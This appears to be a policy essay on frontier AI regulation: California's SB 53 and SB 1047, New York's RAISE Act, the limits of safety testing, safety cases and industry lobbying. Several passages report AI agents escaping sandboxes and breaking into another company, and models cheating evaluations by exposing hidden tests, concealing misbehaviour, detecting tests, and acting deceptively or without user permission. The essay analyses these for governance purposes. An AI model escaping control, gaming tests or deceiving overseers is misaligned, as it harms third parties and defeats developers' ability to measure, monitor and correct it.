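The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did roughly what safety researchers had warned about, but SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. The law requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", a term it defines in four ways.

| Type of incident | Does the Hugging Face breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and this causes death or injury | Probably not. The agents broke into another company's systems, and nobody is known to have been hurt |
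| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Probably not. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | Only in part. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there were no known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly |

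The fourth definition is the only one that does not require actual harm. The agents certainly got around a control when they left their sandbox, but the definition also requires that they deceived OpenAI. An agent can escape a sandbox through an unprotected route without deceiving anyone. The case for reporting would be much stronger if it hid its activity from the company's monitoring.

The law also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but that exception should not cover every escape during testing. If a company tests whether its agents can hack a simulated target, and they deceive the company and attack a real one, the test was not designed to provoke that deception.

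Finally, the deception would have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state could argue that escaping a developer's control is one of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 names. OpenAI could answer that breaking into one company falls far short of causing $1 billion in damage. Both arguments are reasonable, but the company is the first to decide whether an incident counts. If it decides that one does not, the state may never receive a report that would let it disagree.

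Anthropic and Meta would have faced similar problems with their failures that summer, because they would have had to apply the same four definitions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also announced a containment failure, but SB 53 places reporting duties on developers, so the institute would not normally have had to report its failure to California.

SB 53 could still apply to an incident that nobody had to report. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to use a particular method of containing its agents and did not use it, the state could seek a penalty. But if OpenAI had promised only to review containment from time to time, it could have kept that promise and still lost control of the agents.

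The state's first annual summary, due from January 2027, will help test the reporting rule. According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators. If the summary lists almost none from the whole industry, either companies are not reporting what they should or the rule's definition leaves out most of what the state needs to know.

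## Whether AI safety can be tested well enough to write tests into law

The auditors in Gujarat could measure a plant's pollution with an instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. A regulator checking a frontier model needs an equivalent measurement and an equivalent limit. Advocates of stronger rules often assume that good tests exist or soon will. If they are wrong, a law requiring models to pass a test could create another formality.

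### What a legal test needs

The American juice rule is an example of a good legal test. It measures a defined quantity, the number of surviving germs, and competent laboratories can repeat the count and get roughly the same answer. To pass, a treatment must reduce that number 100,000-fold. The result also holds outside the laboratory, because a treatment that kills the germs in one batch of juice will kill them in the next.

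A test of an AI model can fall short on any of these points. "Dangerous" is not a quantity, so a legislature has to pick something narrower, such as the share of simulated company networks that a model can break into. Even then, a small test gives unreliable answers. Take a law that bars the release of any model that breaks into more than one network in twenty, and suppose a model's true success rate is 10%, twice the limit. If the testers use 20 networks, the model passes by breaking into one or none of them, and the chance of that is:

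> 0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.39

If the law also lets the developer repeat the test without changing the model, the chance of passing within three attempts is more than 75%. With 200 networks, the chance of passing a single test falls to about 1%, but somebody has to build 200 realistic networks that differ enough to count as separate trials.

### One model, three scores

Real measurements of frontier models can vary much more than this, for reasons a larger sample would not fix. METR, the testing group that helped to promote scaling policies, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). In some trial submissions, the model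 included code that exposed a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

The model's score depends on how the testers treat those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
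| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; the estimate is far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be under the limit by METR's usual method and over it by either of the others. Even the result from the usual method could be disputed, because the interval around its estimate includes 24 hours. Honest experts hired by the state and the developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

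It is not obvious which method a law should choose. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know how much honest work a model can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that, by that method, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. But a regulator worried about hacking may care most about the cheating, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is close to what a hacker does.

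METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged, from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. This is a sensible way for an expert to work, but a law that relied on it would depend on the expert's judgement, and a developer could challenge an unfavourable judgement in court. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because it had signed a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published post. It said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

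The tests also have to change as models improve. METR (2026) revised its tasks that January, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. A statute that named the old set would soon require testing models on tasks that were easy for them. Naming "METR's current tasks" instead would let a private organisation change the law whenever it changed its test.

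In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time their models pass one of a series of capability thresholds, set partly by a different quantity, perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is about 8, and a better model might score 4.

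A single number like this is attractive to anyone drafting a law, but it has serious problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report citing TechCrunch. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code. In addition, perplexity measures general ability rather than danger. It could help a regulator decide which models to examine, much as SB 53 uses computing power, but it could not show that a model was safe to release.

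### What a pass shows about the next request

Better benchmarks may not be enough to support regulation. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that a safety test can do so only if a causal theory connects the test to what happens afterwards. Regulators can learn something about crashes at 20 miles per hour from a crash test at 35, because force equals mass times acceleration and a gentler stop produces less force. Drug trials similarly rely on biological theories about which patients are alike. No such theory connects one answer from a large language model to its next, because training encodes the model's behaviour in billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret.

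One hypothetical example is a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests from children. A regulator tests it with a list of safe and dangerous requests, and every dangerous one happens to contain the word "help". A model that refuses anything containing "help" gets a perfect score, but it answers a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". Publishing the training data and the model's design would not solve this problem, because people still could not tell from them which pattern the model had learned.

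The argument rules out guarantees, but it leaves room for useful evidence. Testers do not need to understand a model to estimate how often it fails, provided that they test it on a random sample of what its users really ask. If a model answers 3,000 random requests without one dangerous response, the testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. At exactly that rate, the chance of 3,000 clean answers would be:

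> (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A limit of one dangerous response in a thousand would be good enough for some products, but a model that handles 100 million requests a day could then give up to 100,000 dangerous responses daily. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million answers, none of them dangerous. A random sample also reflects what ordinary users ask, while an attacker keeps trying until a request works. Sampling therefore suits everyday harms much better than the catastrophes that SB 53 covers.

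The comparison with cars is less simple than Stanovsky and colleagues suggest. The American crash standard they cite once required air bags to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man at 30 miles per hour. Carmakers met this requirement with air bags so forceful that they killed dozens of children in low-speed crashes. The physics was sound, but the dummy did not represent everyone in the car. The government then rewrote the test and continued to require crash testing.

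A regulator also learns more from a failed safety test than from a passed one. If testers get a model to produce working instructions for a nerve agent even once, they have shown that it can, without needing a theory of how it generalises. A law could therefore block models that fail without treating those that pass as safe.

Stanovsky and colleagues want people to approve every high-risk decision that such systems make, at least until the science improves. For low-risk uses, they would require clear warnings that failures will happen. Human approval is a reasonable safeguard for a medical diagnosis, but it would work less well for an AI agent that takes thousands of small actions a day, because approval would soon become box-ticking too, with the person responsible approving actions without looking at them.

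### How Volkswagen passed

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The official test ran each car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and the software could recognise the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The pollution controls worked during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

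These cars had passed a substantive test with a numerical limit. *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) treats the scandal as both a fraud and a weakness of performance-based regulation, which sets a result and leaves the method to the company. Regulators can measure only a sample of journeys, which gives manufacturers a reason to design for the sample. In an earlier case, makers of heavy truck engines settled with the US government in 1998 over engines that met the limits in the official test but polluted more on the highway. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) finds that the case for such rules rests largely on theory, with little research on how well they work. This is a problem for critics who want to replace documentation duties with tests, because Bennear's study provides some evidence that planning duties can work.

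The legal limit was still valuable. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by measuring emissions on real roads, and because the law set a numerical limit, they could show how far the cars exceeded it. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The European Union added road tests to its laboratory tests. A comparable AI law would let officials examine models before release, test them without warning, and monitor how they behave in use.

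An AI model could do better on an official safety test than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's cars did on emissions tests, even if nobody wrote software to cheat. Training a model on tasks that resemble the test would raise its score without making it much safer. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it would be to set a pass mark for honesty. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this, since the company would probably also have caught something worse. If a later model showed far less bad behaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A law that blocked models for detected deception would reward developers of honest models, but also developers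 whose models hid their deception well. METR thinks outsiders can tell the difference only with deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release tests do not provide.

Imperfect tests can still stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. The new model was also too willing to go ahead without a user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Comparing a model with its predecessor needs no absolute pass mark, and a legislature could easily require each model to be no worse than the last. But that rule would be easiest on the developer whose last model was the most dangerous. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the model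 would not be good for users.

### Damage that a company cannot pay for

A legislature could try to avoid the measurement problem by making companies pay for the harm they cause. A court would then need to judge only what had already happened. But a developer cannot lose more than it owns, a limit economists call the "judgment-proof problem", after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell.

The limit on what a bankrupt company can pay weakens its incentive to prevent a disaster, and can also remove any financial reason to make one smaller. Suppose a developer with $10 billion could spend $50 million on an emergency shutdown system that would cut the damage from an accident from $100 billion to $20 billion. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening, the system is worth $800 million to the public. But the accident would bankrupt the developer with or without the system, so liability alone gives it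 no reason to buy one.

Compulsory insurance might help, as it does for American nuclear power plants, because insurers could charge careless developers more. However, an insurer would struggle to cover $100 billion. To set a price, it would also have to estimate the risk, and for that it would want the tests that an outcome rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that a company pays while it still can. Courts would then have to estimate how close an accident had come to catastrophe, which is also difficult. Liability is a better deterrent against harm that a company can afford to pay for, such as a break-in at another business.

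### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic has imposed tests with expensive consequences on itself. Under its 2023 scaling policy, it compared its models with a series of capability thresholds and committed to pause if a model was about to reach one before the matching safeguards were ready. The third version of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, doesn't include the commitment to pause.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund explain the company's two main reasons for changing its policy. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

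The thresholds were vague enough for this to matter. According to Williams and Freund, one threshold described a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. People could disagree about whether a model met that description if it wrote excellent code but failed to notice that an experiment was pointless. Anthropic did not always resolve such doubts in its own favour. In May 2025, it strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons, though it had not confirmed this.

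The new policy replaces that research threshold and a higher one with a single test, whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It keeps the existing safeguards, but Anthropic's commitment to protect its models from theft by foreign governments is now a recommendation for the whole industry. The company also promises a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months, which will estimate the overall danger and explain why the company decided to proceed.

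So Anthropic dropped a test it could fail and added more documentation in its place. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better to be honest than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. A company may well report more candidly if admitting danger does not force it to stop work. But Williams and Freund also expect that publishing an alarming report and releasing the model anyway would not get the same reaction as a pause.

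Critics can reply that somebody else should judge a company's models if the company is tempted to misjudge them. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact, so it "will effectively be grading its own homework". An outsider must review a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. Williams and Freund also think a company that blames competition for its decision should campaign harder for regulation.

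The reply is convincing because both of Anthropic's reasons are much weaker against a law than against a voluntary promise. A law would also bind a company's competitors, at least within the country that passed it. An independent judge would lose nothing by declaring a threshold crossed. In Gujarat, auditors reported the truth far more often once they no longer depended on the plants they were checking.

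An outside judge would still face ambiguous evidence and might instead be too cautious, since officials who expect blame for a disaster but not for a delay tend to avoid risk. A law could reduce the pressure on both sides by making the consequences more gradual, so that crossing a threshold led to closer monitoring or a limited release before a halt.

### Safety cases as a middle way

Some industries have no single decisive test for safety and require a safety case instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator writes the case, and the regulator must accept it before the installation can operate.

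A developer would start with a claim about a particular use of a model, such as "this training run will not cause serious harm outside the company". It would then divide the claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each. For instance, it might claim that agents will rarely escape their sandbox and that monitors will catch most of those that do. It could test the first claim by having its strongest models try to break out, and the second by staging escapes to see whether the monitors catch them. The developer would also have to state its assumptions and look for reasons the argument might be wrong.

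Suppose an agent escapes in one training run out of 100, and the monitors miss one escape in 20. If the two failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in one run out of 2,000. But an agent that can break out of a sandbox may also be good at hiding. If the monitors miss half of the real escapes, the rate is one in 200, ten times as high. A good safety case states the assumption of independence, so a reviewer can challenge it. An ordinary safety framework can promise "multiple layers of protection" without discussing whether they would all fail together.

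OpenAI took up the idea after its agents' escapes in the summer of 2026. That September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI called a safety case the "aspirational north star" for this documentation. It admitted that making safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

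The practical measures were fairly specific. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they included records of agents' actions that nobody could alter and a live monitoring system that could pause a run by itself. But they covered only this stage of training, not the use of models inside the company or by the public. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the September plan would be enough but thought that, fully implemented, it would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

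The main weakness of OpenAI's process is that OpenAI runs it. Its reviews may go to an internal advisory group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Nobody outside the company has to accept its safety argument, whereas the British regulator has to accept the one for an oil platform.

Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the work had become a box-ticking exercise. The people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for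 more than 30 years was "safe anyway". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved when it handed the work over, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He therefore wanted to improve safety cases rather than abolish them. He argued that they should be short and easy to understand, and that the organisation operating the aircraft should write them itself. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would not start by assuming the system is safe.

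A long safety record is unlikely to make a frontier developer complacent, since each model is new. But the developer may have spent heavily on a model and promised customers a release date, which gives the people writing its safety case a strong reason to reach the conclusion that suits the business. The Nimrod inquiry also suggests that appointing an independent reviewer does not help if the reviewer fails to read the case critically.

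### Principles first and rules later

A safety case lets the developer choose its methods, while a legal test fixes at least some of them in advance. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares these approaches more generally. A principle might be that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", while a rule might name the protocol that a developer must use to test for dangerous capabilities. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce and give companies more certainty about what they have to do. But they can go out of date quickly and encourage a box-ticking attitude, while principles are more adaptable.

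As a specific requirement, the chapter gives the example of a rule that developers must train models with feedback from human raters. A developer that found a safer method would still have to use the old one. Under the principle, it could switch at once, but a regulator that doubted the new method would have to show that the model was unsafe.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and making them more specific over time. Meanwhile, they say, regulators and outside bodies should closely watch how developers comply, and governments should urgently build their own expertise. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), another GovAI paper, similarly proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for Britain to oversee the development of the most advanced AI.

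Schuett and colleagues list several assumptions behind the recommendation. They assume that people understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have different incentives from the public. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that large developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. Anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

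METR's difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol supports the assumption that safety practices are still immature. The claim about regulators is more doubtful, because few people are qualified to audit a frontier model. Still, an official who reviews a safety case can ask why a model's time horizon is 11 hours by one method and 270 hours by another. A legislature writing a test into law would have had to choose a method before anyone knew how much the result depended on it.

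In SB 53, California gave developers the flexibility that Schuett and colleagues recommend, but without the close oversight or a general principle that models must be safe, so this argument does not support the law as it stands.

The right balance between precise rules and broad principles can also differ from one duty to the next. A legislature can already precisely require developers to report incidents within 15 days, keep unalterable records of what their agents do, or give outside testers a month with each model before release. An inspector can check whether a company has done these things without measuring how dangerous its model is. Judging whether the remaining danger is acceptable is much harder, and for now a law can probably provide for that only through a principle and a regulator able to reject a developer's argument.

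## Whether the shared criticism has helped deregulation

California and New York both considered bills with a broad rule against releasing AI models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Neither state enacted that rule, and the laws they did enact rely mostly on documents. Safety researchers and opponents of regulation have both dismissed such documents as paperwork, so the researchers may have unintentionally helped the opponents.

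### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would be an opponent of a bill quoting a safety researcher who calls it ineffective. Shared wording is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how distinctive the words are. A lobbyist who complained of "toothless frameworks" might well have borrowed the phrase from someone like Dickens, but anyone could think of "paperwork" independently. Dates can rule out influence, because an article published in 2026 cannot have changed a bill that passed in September 2025.

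The reasons officials give are also evidence of whether the criticism has helped deregulation. A governor who weakens a law because it costs too much has accepted an argument about burden. The box-ticking criticism is a likelier cause if the governor says the law would not make anyone safer. But officials don't always give their real reasons, so the criticism may have influenced some who never mention it.

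Even a direct quotation would not show that the criticism changed the outcome, because AI companies have other ways to persuade politicians, including money. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that a16z hired one of Governor Newsom's closest advisers to lobby against SB 1047. Transformer cites a Politico report that OpenAI hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties in the year before August 2025. Meta then launched a super PAC, a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections. a16z and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, Leading the Future.

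Politicians may also worry about jobs and tax revenue. A state watchdog has estimated that the industry could add more than $400 billion to California's economy by 2030, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Some fear that regulation would help China overtake the United States, and others would prefer one national rule to fifty state rules. A politician could hold any of these views and still believe that safety documents work well.

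### SB 1047 and the "false sense of security"

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required much more than documents. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess its dangers and make reasonable efforts to prevent them. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have set the auditing standards.

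If a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, those maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

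Opponents attacked these duties directly. In a letter to Senator Wiener that August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to the new liability, the shutdown rule and the audits. It said there were no standard measures of safety for the audits to use, and warned that Chinese companies were catching up quickly. It also called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil", because the law already banned biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

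The same letter contained an early version of the box-ticking criticism. The draft at the time required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms their models might cause. a16z predicted that lawyers would tell startups to protect themselves by listing a long series of risks, "diluting their informational value". To support this, it cited a 2021 accounting study that linked very high levels of financial disclosure to worse decisions by analysts.

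Campos had criticised companies' scaling policies the year before, but a16z relied on accounting research for this argument. The bill it was attacking also included audits, liability and a ban on dangerous releases, so opponents were complaining that documents tell people little even when a bill required more than documents.

Some of SB 1047's supporters made the bill sound like a documentation requirement too. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, wrote that its safeguards mostly meant having a policy, telling people what it was and following it. That was a reasonable reply to claims that the bill would crush the industry, but it may have made the bill easier to dismiss as paperwork.

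San Francisco Public Press counts 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition. *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) describes a "winning crusade" by A16z.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he warned the state Senate that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology". He was concerned that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This is not the box-ticking criticism, although the quotation sounds like it out of context. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

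A law with excellent tests would have the same gap if it left out developers of dangerous small models. The natural remedy is to cover more developers or regulate by use, and neither requires fewer documents. Newsom wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that consequences for bad actors must be enforceable. He gave no sign in the message that he thought written protocols were worthless, or that safety researchers had persuaded him the bill was too weak.

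In July 2025, a coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce quoted the passage containing Newsom's phrase in a letter about SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The coalition used it much as Newsom had, to argue that a law should cover risky models whatever the size of their developer. The trade groups clearly borrowed the language, but they took it from a governor and used it to argue about scope.

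### How SB 53 lost its audits

From the start, Wiener's next bill left out SB 1047's liability for harm. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he ended one of his social media messages announcing the July 2025 amendments by promising "No liability".

The bill became stronger for a few weeks. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), an Assembly committee added independent audits in July despite renewed objections from technology companies. From 2030, an auditor would have checked each year whether a large developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol. The auditor would also have reported any passage too unclear to show whether the company had complied.

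That second check is close to what safety-minded critics now say SB 53 lacks. The Attorney General would have learned from it when a company's promise was too vague to enforce, though it would not have made the company promise more.

Legislators then removed the audits and much else from the bill in late August and early September. The California State Assembly analysis of the final bill says they narrowed it "to address opposition concerns".

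| Provision | After the July hearing | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Detail in the published framework | Tests and safeguards "in specific detail" | How the company "approaches" each topic |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk from a company's own use of its models | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
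| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for repeated, knowing violations that create serious danger | $1 million |
| First late report, if unintentional and not dangerous | Up to $10,000, waived if the company fixes it within 30 days | Up to $1 million, depending on severity |

The higher revenue threshold probably mattered less than the loss of the audits. According to San Francisco Public Press, five Bay Area companies met both final thresholds: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They are among the developers that worry the public most. But a smaller company that trains a very dangerous model can now avoid the heavier duties for longer.

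It is harder to find out who asked for each change. Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in discussions. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the newspaper asked who had made individual edits and why, his staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

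Industry influence on the final bill is well documented, although nobody has publicly matched each deletion to a particular company. Doubts about whether the audits would be effective may have contributed to their removal. In July, the Assembly committee acknowledged concerns that there were too few qualified auditors and no settled standards for them to use, and it responded by delaying the requirement until 2030. If the shortage of auditors had been the only problem, legislators could have kept that date or chosen a later one instead of removing the audits.

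There is much less reason to think that safety researchers helped remove the audits. Dozens of groups registered support for SB 53, including the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Midas Project, although the committee cautioned that some might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments. Stanford Law School's gap analysis and the brief by Americans for Responsible Innovation both came out after the bill had passed. Campos's essay came out earlier, but he wanted governments to demand more of companies.

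Anthropic, which supported SB 53, argued publicly against stricter duties. In its endorsement letter, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Because Anthropic presents itself as focused on safety, legislators who wanted a lighter law could point to its support. But Anthropic was arguing that disclosure worked, which is the opposite of the box-ticking criticism. It said that without the bill, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

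### New York adopts California's text

In September 2025, New York's RAISE Act still looked stronger than California's bill. San Francisco Public Press noted that the version awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision kept fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. The bill also let state officials read most of what a company redacted from its published safety plan. The newspaper suggested that New York's bill might have withstood industry lobbying better than California's.

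Governor Kathy Hochul later sent legislators a version of New York's AI bill that replaced the original text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. The article relies on unnamed people who had seen the document or knew about the negotiations. One of them said the new version dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of harm, as well as a duty to have detailed safety standards that reasonably reduce that risk.

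Hochul's edits were an offer in a negotiation, so they are an imperfect guide to the final law. For example, the source said the edits removed a requirement to report security incidents, but the law New York enacted that December requires incident reports. The final law omits the bill's unreasonable-risk ban.

AI companies and startups had been urging New York to follow SB 53 more closely. In the same week as Hochul's edits, Leading the Future began advertising against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly and a candidate for Congress. The advertisements claimed that the bill would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs".

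This is the clearest public example in either state of opponents arguing that a frontier AI bill would not work. But the bill still contained the ban on unreasonable risk. Anyone who sincerely thought it would fail to protect people should have wanted to strengthen it, but replacing it with SB 53 weakened it. Hochul's spokesperson described the governor's approach as "common-sense laws to protect children, families, and consumers" and did not say that the original bill was ineffective.

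The advertisements may have made the original bill harder to defend. Hochul may also have wanted two large states to have matching rules, or to avoid a fight with the industry. There is no sign that either she or Leading the Future relied on safety researchers.

New York provides better evidence for a different worry, that a weak law can displace a stronger one. By the time Hochul edited the RAISE Act, California had enacted a complete alternative, SB 53, which the industry preferred to New York's bill. Campos had feared something like this in 2023. But without SB 53 as a compromise, Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act. Opponents of stricter rules asked for a documentation duty in this case, which shows that such a duty can be useful to them.

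### Did the same people weaken the bills and then call them paperwork?

These histories suggest a damaging pattern in which companies persuade legislators to remove the parts of a bill that would constrain them, then dismiss the rest as paperwork. Safety researchers who also dismiss the rest could unknowingly help the companies discredit it.

Transformer's reporting comes closest to describing this. In September 2025, it wrote that a16z, the startup investor Y Combinator and trade groups like the Chamber of Progress had fought SB 1047 over its liability rules. It reported that the industry was now objecting instead that SB 53 would make companies file needless paperwork, reveal trade secrets and cope with different laws in each state. Opponents raised these objections mostly in private, in Wiener's office.

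The account is second-hand and does not attribute the paperwork complaint to any one group. "Needless paperwork" could also mean that the documents were useless or just that they were a nuisance. On-the-record statements are more varied.

| Group | On the stricter provisions | On documentation |
|---|---|---|
| a16z | Opposed SB 1047's liability, audits and shutdown rule | Said in 2024 that lawyers would pad SB 1047's risk certificates; warned in 2025 that SB 53 would hurt startups |
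| Chamber of Progress | Opposed SB 1047, including its liability rules | Said in July 2025 that SB 53 required an "impractical level of detailed planning and documentation" |
| California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups | Asked for narrower definitions and less detailed disclosures in July 2025 | Objected in September 2025 to a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error" |
| AI companies and startups lobbying in New York | Sought major changes to the RAISE Act | Asked for a law more like SB 53 |

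The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition fits the pattern best. In July, it complained that SB 53 would force companies to publish far too much detail about their tests and security, and compared this to a bank posting the location of its security cameras online. The objection is sensible for some kinds of information, although the bill already allowed redactions. Legislators then removed the requirement for "specific detail", and in September the coalition thanked them for it.

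A framework with fewer details is harder to enforce and easier for a careless company to satisfy. In that sense, the coalition helped make SB 53 more open to the box-ticking criticism. In the same September letter, it asked the state to focus on material failures and ignore technical paperwork errors.

But the coalition wanted a smaller penalty for mistakes and at least 60 days to correct them. It did not argue that California should scrap the weakened documents as useless. It had a point about the penalty, because the final amendments replaced a $10,000 maximum for minor, unintentional mistakes with a general maximum of $1 million. A court is very unlikely to impose the full amount for a late report, since the penalty depends on the violation's severity, but a company's lawyers would still worry about it.

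The Chamber of Progress complained about documentation before the July committee had added the audits, so it could not have been responding to their removal. a16z had made its argument about uninformative certificates a year earlier. When Newsom signed SB 53, the firm's Collin McCune warned that it "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players", according to Project Liberty. His colleague Martin Casado had called the bill more balanced than SB 1047, so the firm was not dismissing it as a law without substance.

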